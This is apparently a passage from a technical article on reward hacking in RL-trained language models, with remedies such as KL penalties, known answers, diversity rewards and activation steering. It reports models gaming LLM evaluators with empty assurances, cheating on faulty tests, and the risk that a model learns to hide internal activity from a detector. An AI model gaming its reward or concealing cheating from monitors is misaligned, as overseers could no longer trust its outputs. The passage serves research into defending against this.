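Blind human ratings easily reveal a collapse, but detecting a small decline takes many comparisons. With 200 comparisons, excluding ties, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a win rate below 57% could be chance. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,400 comparisons. A developer can score every saved version of the policy with a held-out metric and collect human ratings for only a few, including the final one.

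Human ratings also contain errors. At WMT25, the correlation between annotators who rated the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and two language pairs had only one annotator each. Some Serbian annotators left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors.

An LLM judge can match an individual annotator. In a test for *Hy-MT3*, the LLM judge TransRubric agreed with the experts' preferred translation in 59.9% of pairs, while ten annotators averaged 54.7%. TransRubric's scores also varied much less between repeated runs than the annotators' scores did from one person to another. A consistent judge can still be unsafe as a reward, because a policy learns a recurring error more easily than a random one.

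At WMT25, an automatic ranking determined which systems people would rate, which gave entrants an incentive to tune their systems on metrics just to reach the human evaluation. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people rate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, which removes that incentive.

Developers can also check whether the reward favours particular words, as OpenAI did when it traced the cause of the goblins. This takes little extra compute with GRPO, which already generates several texts for each prompt. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the average reward of the texts without a given word from the average reward of those with it, and averages the differences over all prompts. If stories with "shimmering" average 0.62 and other stories for the same prompts average 0.55, the word is associated with a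 reward 0.07 higher.

Such a gap doesn't prove that the reward is flawed, because better stories might use the word more often. Developers can run a cleaner test by replacing the word in the same stories and scoring them again. The method also works for length, headings or stock openings, but it finds only features that somebody has thought to count. It would probably have missed the short remarks added to the video subtitles unless someone had searched for text with no counterpart in the source.

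### KL penalties and early stopping

The table shows where researchers have tried the main remedies. Trying a remedy on prose does not always mean that people judged the result.

| Remedy | Prose | Maths or code |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Summaries, general instructions, translation | Maths |
| Early stopping | General instructions, with a model in place of human raters | School maths |
| Several scorers | Translation | School maths |
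| A few known answers | None | School maths |
| Length or brevity terms | Literary translation, long-form writing | School maths |
| Diversity rewards | Literary translation | Maths and code |
| Steering internal activity | Short answers and stories, after training | Code, after training |

The KL penalty prevented some obvious failures in the RL4LMs experiments. It limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but doesn't ensure that the writing improves. In theory, it can fail completely if the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with a KL penalty, yet its automatic scores still overstated its quality.

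The penalty also limits useful changes. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, set the penalty's weight to zero so that their model could move away from its usual, safe vocabulary. They relied on other parts of the reward to keep the translations accurate.

Early stopping, which had much the same effect as a KL penalty in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, ends training before quality falls. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, as a study of school mathematics by Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, shows. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base without giving it the correct answers. After each attempt, an evaluator model answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was

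$$r = \log p(\text{Yes}),$$

where $p(\text{Yes})$ is the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the same model as the policy and changed along with it.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the correct answers. With further training, however, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. The model had learned to write text that made a "Yes" more likely whether or not the answer was right.

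How soon accuracy declined depended on the evaluator. When Rentschler and Roberts used other models as fixed evaluators, accuracy with two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, started to decline even in the shorter runs. A number of training steps that is safe with one evaluator may therefore be too many with another.

Stopping training when text quality peaks avoids the collapse, but leaves the evaluator just as easy to exploit. Developers also need a trustworthy measure of quality to find the peak. In school mathematics, a program can compare the model's answers with the correct ones. For essays, developers have only held-out metrics and human ratings, and may notice a gradual decline too late.

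### Several scorers

Averaging several scorers makes a reward harder to game only to the extent that their errors are independent. The evidence from translation is mixed. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* found that combining metrics and adding a supervised loss made training more robust. But Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward combined three different kinds of metric and still produced a misleading lead.

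In a more direct test, Rentschler and Roberts averaged the log-probabilities of "Yes" from the policy and from fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. The four models came from different developers, but apparently they all tended to agree with confident statements.

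Combining the scores differently would not necessarily help. For English-Czech, three of the five metrics in WMT25's ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. Replacing one of the three learned metrics with a different kind of check would probably help more than adding a fourth learned metric.

### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by giving the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the training problems. With 10% of the answers, accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training, and with 1% it fell only slightly. The policy's input never included these answers, so it did not indicate which problems the evaluator had answers for.

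They explain that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgements of correctness. The form of the reward may also help explain why having known answers for 1% of problems was nearly enough. Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.97 to 0.99 on problems without known answers but leads the policy to a wrong answer. The reward rises by $\log(0.99/0.97)$, or 0.02, on each of these problems. On a problem with a known answer, the evaluator might give the wrong solution a probability of only 0.01, which lowers the reward by $\log(0.97/0.01)$, or 4.6. Averaged over all problems, that loss is about 0.046, more than twice the gain.

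This calculation depends on Rentschler and Roberts having left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, the large differences on problems with known answers would shrink to the same scale as the small differences on other problems, and 1% might no longer be enough.

The remedy is promising but untested for writing. A story has no correct answer to reveal. For translation, the nearest equivalent might be a small set of sentences whose names, numbers and negations a person has checked. For essays, a developer could give the judge verified facts about some of the topics. Either would protect accuracy much better than style. POLARIS already put a human story into each group to give the model a better example to learn from, but did not test whether this prevented a collapse.

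### Length penalties and diversity rewards

Some remedies change the reward to block a known way of exploiting it. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör needed such a change after they added a reward for variety to their literary translation system, a Qwen3-14B model trained to translate between English and Turkish and between English and German. In early runs, the translations became much longer, because a longer text contains more distinct word pairs. Quality fell and training slowed down.

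They added a penalty based on the number of words in the translation, $l_{\text{gen}}$, and in the reference, $l_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \max\left(-\left|\ln\frac{l_{\text{gen}}}{l_{\text{ref}}}\right|,\; -2\right).$$

A translation that is 10% too long loses about 0.1, and one that is twice or half as long as the reference loses 0.69. The limit of −2 stops a few extreme outputs from dominating the update. The full reward was

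$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{BLEU}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{COMET}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{div}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{len}}.$$

With these weights, doubling the length subtracts 0.069 from the total reward, so the total rises only if the diversity reward increases by more than 0.35 or the quality scores improve.

This penalty suits translation because the reference translation indicates a sensible length. For an essay or a story, the developer has to choose a target length, as LongWriter-Zero did with its range of word counts. A length penalty also doesn't prevent the model from exploiting the score in ways unrelated to length.

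The diversity reward is meant to counter a different effect of training, in which the policy settles on a few safe phrasings. One version measures how much each translation adds to the variety of its group. It divides the number of different word pairs in the group by the total number of word pairs to get the group's diversity, $D(G)$. The reward for translation $o_i$ is then

$$R_{\text{div}}(o_i) = \mathrm{clip}\big(0.5 + 5\,[D(G) - D(G \setminus \{o_i\})],\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

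where $G \setminus \{o_i\}$ is the group without that translation.

Suppose a group of three translations contains "the old man wept" twice and "the aged man cried" once. The group has nine pairs of adjacent words, six of them distinct, so its diversity is 0.67. Removing "the aged man cried" would lower the diversity to 0.5, so that translation adds 0.17 and earns the maximum reward of 1. Removing one of the duplicates would raise the diversity to 1, so each duplicate earns 0. Another version of the reward uses BLEU to compare each translation with the others in its group and gives higher rewards to less similar ones.

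The reward favours differences whether or not they are improvements. The mistranslation "the aged man slept" would earn as much as "the aged man cried", and only the BLEU and COMET terms would penalise it. The reward also compares several translations of the same sentence, but a reader usually sees only one, and a more varied group does not guarantee that this one will have a richer vocabulary.

Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör report that translation quality and vocabulary both improved, and that their models came close to leading commercial systems. They measured quality with automatic metrics, including BLEU and COMET, which were used in the reward, and two metrics related to COMET. They also used BLEURT, which is better evidence because it was not in the reward and has a different developer, but it does not measure whether readers of fiction prefer the translations.

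### Steering the trained model

The last remedy changes the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its training. In October 2026 experiments, Meek and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity as it worked on programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating. They compared the activity in passages where it cheated with that in passages where it declined to. The difference gave a direction $v$ in the model's internal space along which activity tended to be higher during cheating.

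Their most cautious method, called capping, acts only when the activity goes too far in that direction. At each token of the model's reasoning, it changes the internal state $h_t$ to

$$h_t - \max(0,\; v^\top h_t - \tau)\,v,$$

where $v^\top h_t$ measures how far the state lies in the cheating direction and $\tau$ is the highest value allowed. If the limit is 3 and the state measures 5, the method removes the extra 2. If the state measures 2, nothing changes.

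Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the faulty problems. Capping lowered this rate to 3% or less without significantly reducing the model's ability to solve normal problems. A stronger method, which adds a specially trained direction to every reasoning token, lowered the rate to zero. But simply adding rules against reward hacking to the prompt lowered it to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect such prompts to become less reliable in very long tasks, where the model may lose track of the rules.

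After adjusting the limits on 91 short natural-language tasks, Meek and colleagues found that steering also reduced reward hacking on 309 others. They also had the model write short stories in which a character is asked a question and would suffer for answering honestly. Steering towards the cheating direction made the characters lie more often, and steering away from it made them lie somewhat less. The direction may therefore represent something like dishonesty in general. If so, suppressing it could make it harder for the model to write a convincing liar.

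All these results come from a single model, and the method may not work for habits such as a drift towards longer sentences or more jargon, which may produce no internal sign of cheating to suppress. Developers could instead penalise internal activity linked to cheating during training, but Meek and colleagues avoided this because a capable model can learn to hide the activity that a detector looks for. The detector would then be another proxy that the policy could exploit.
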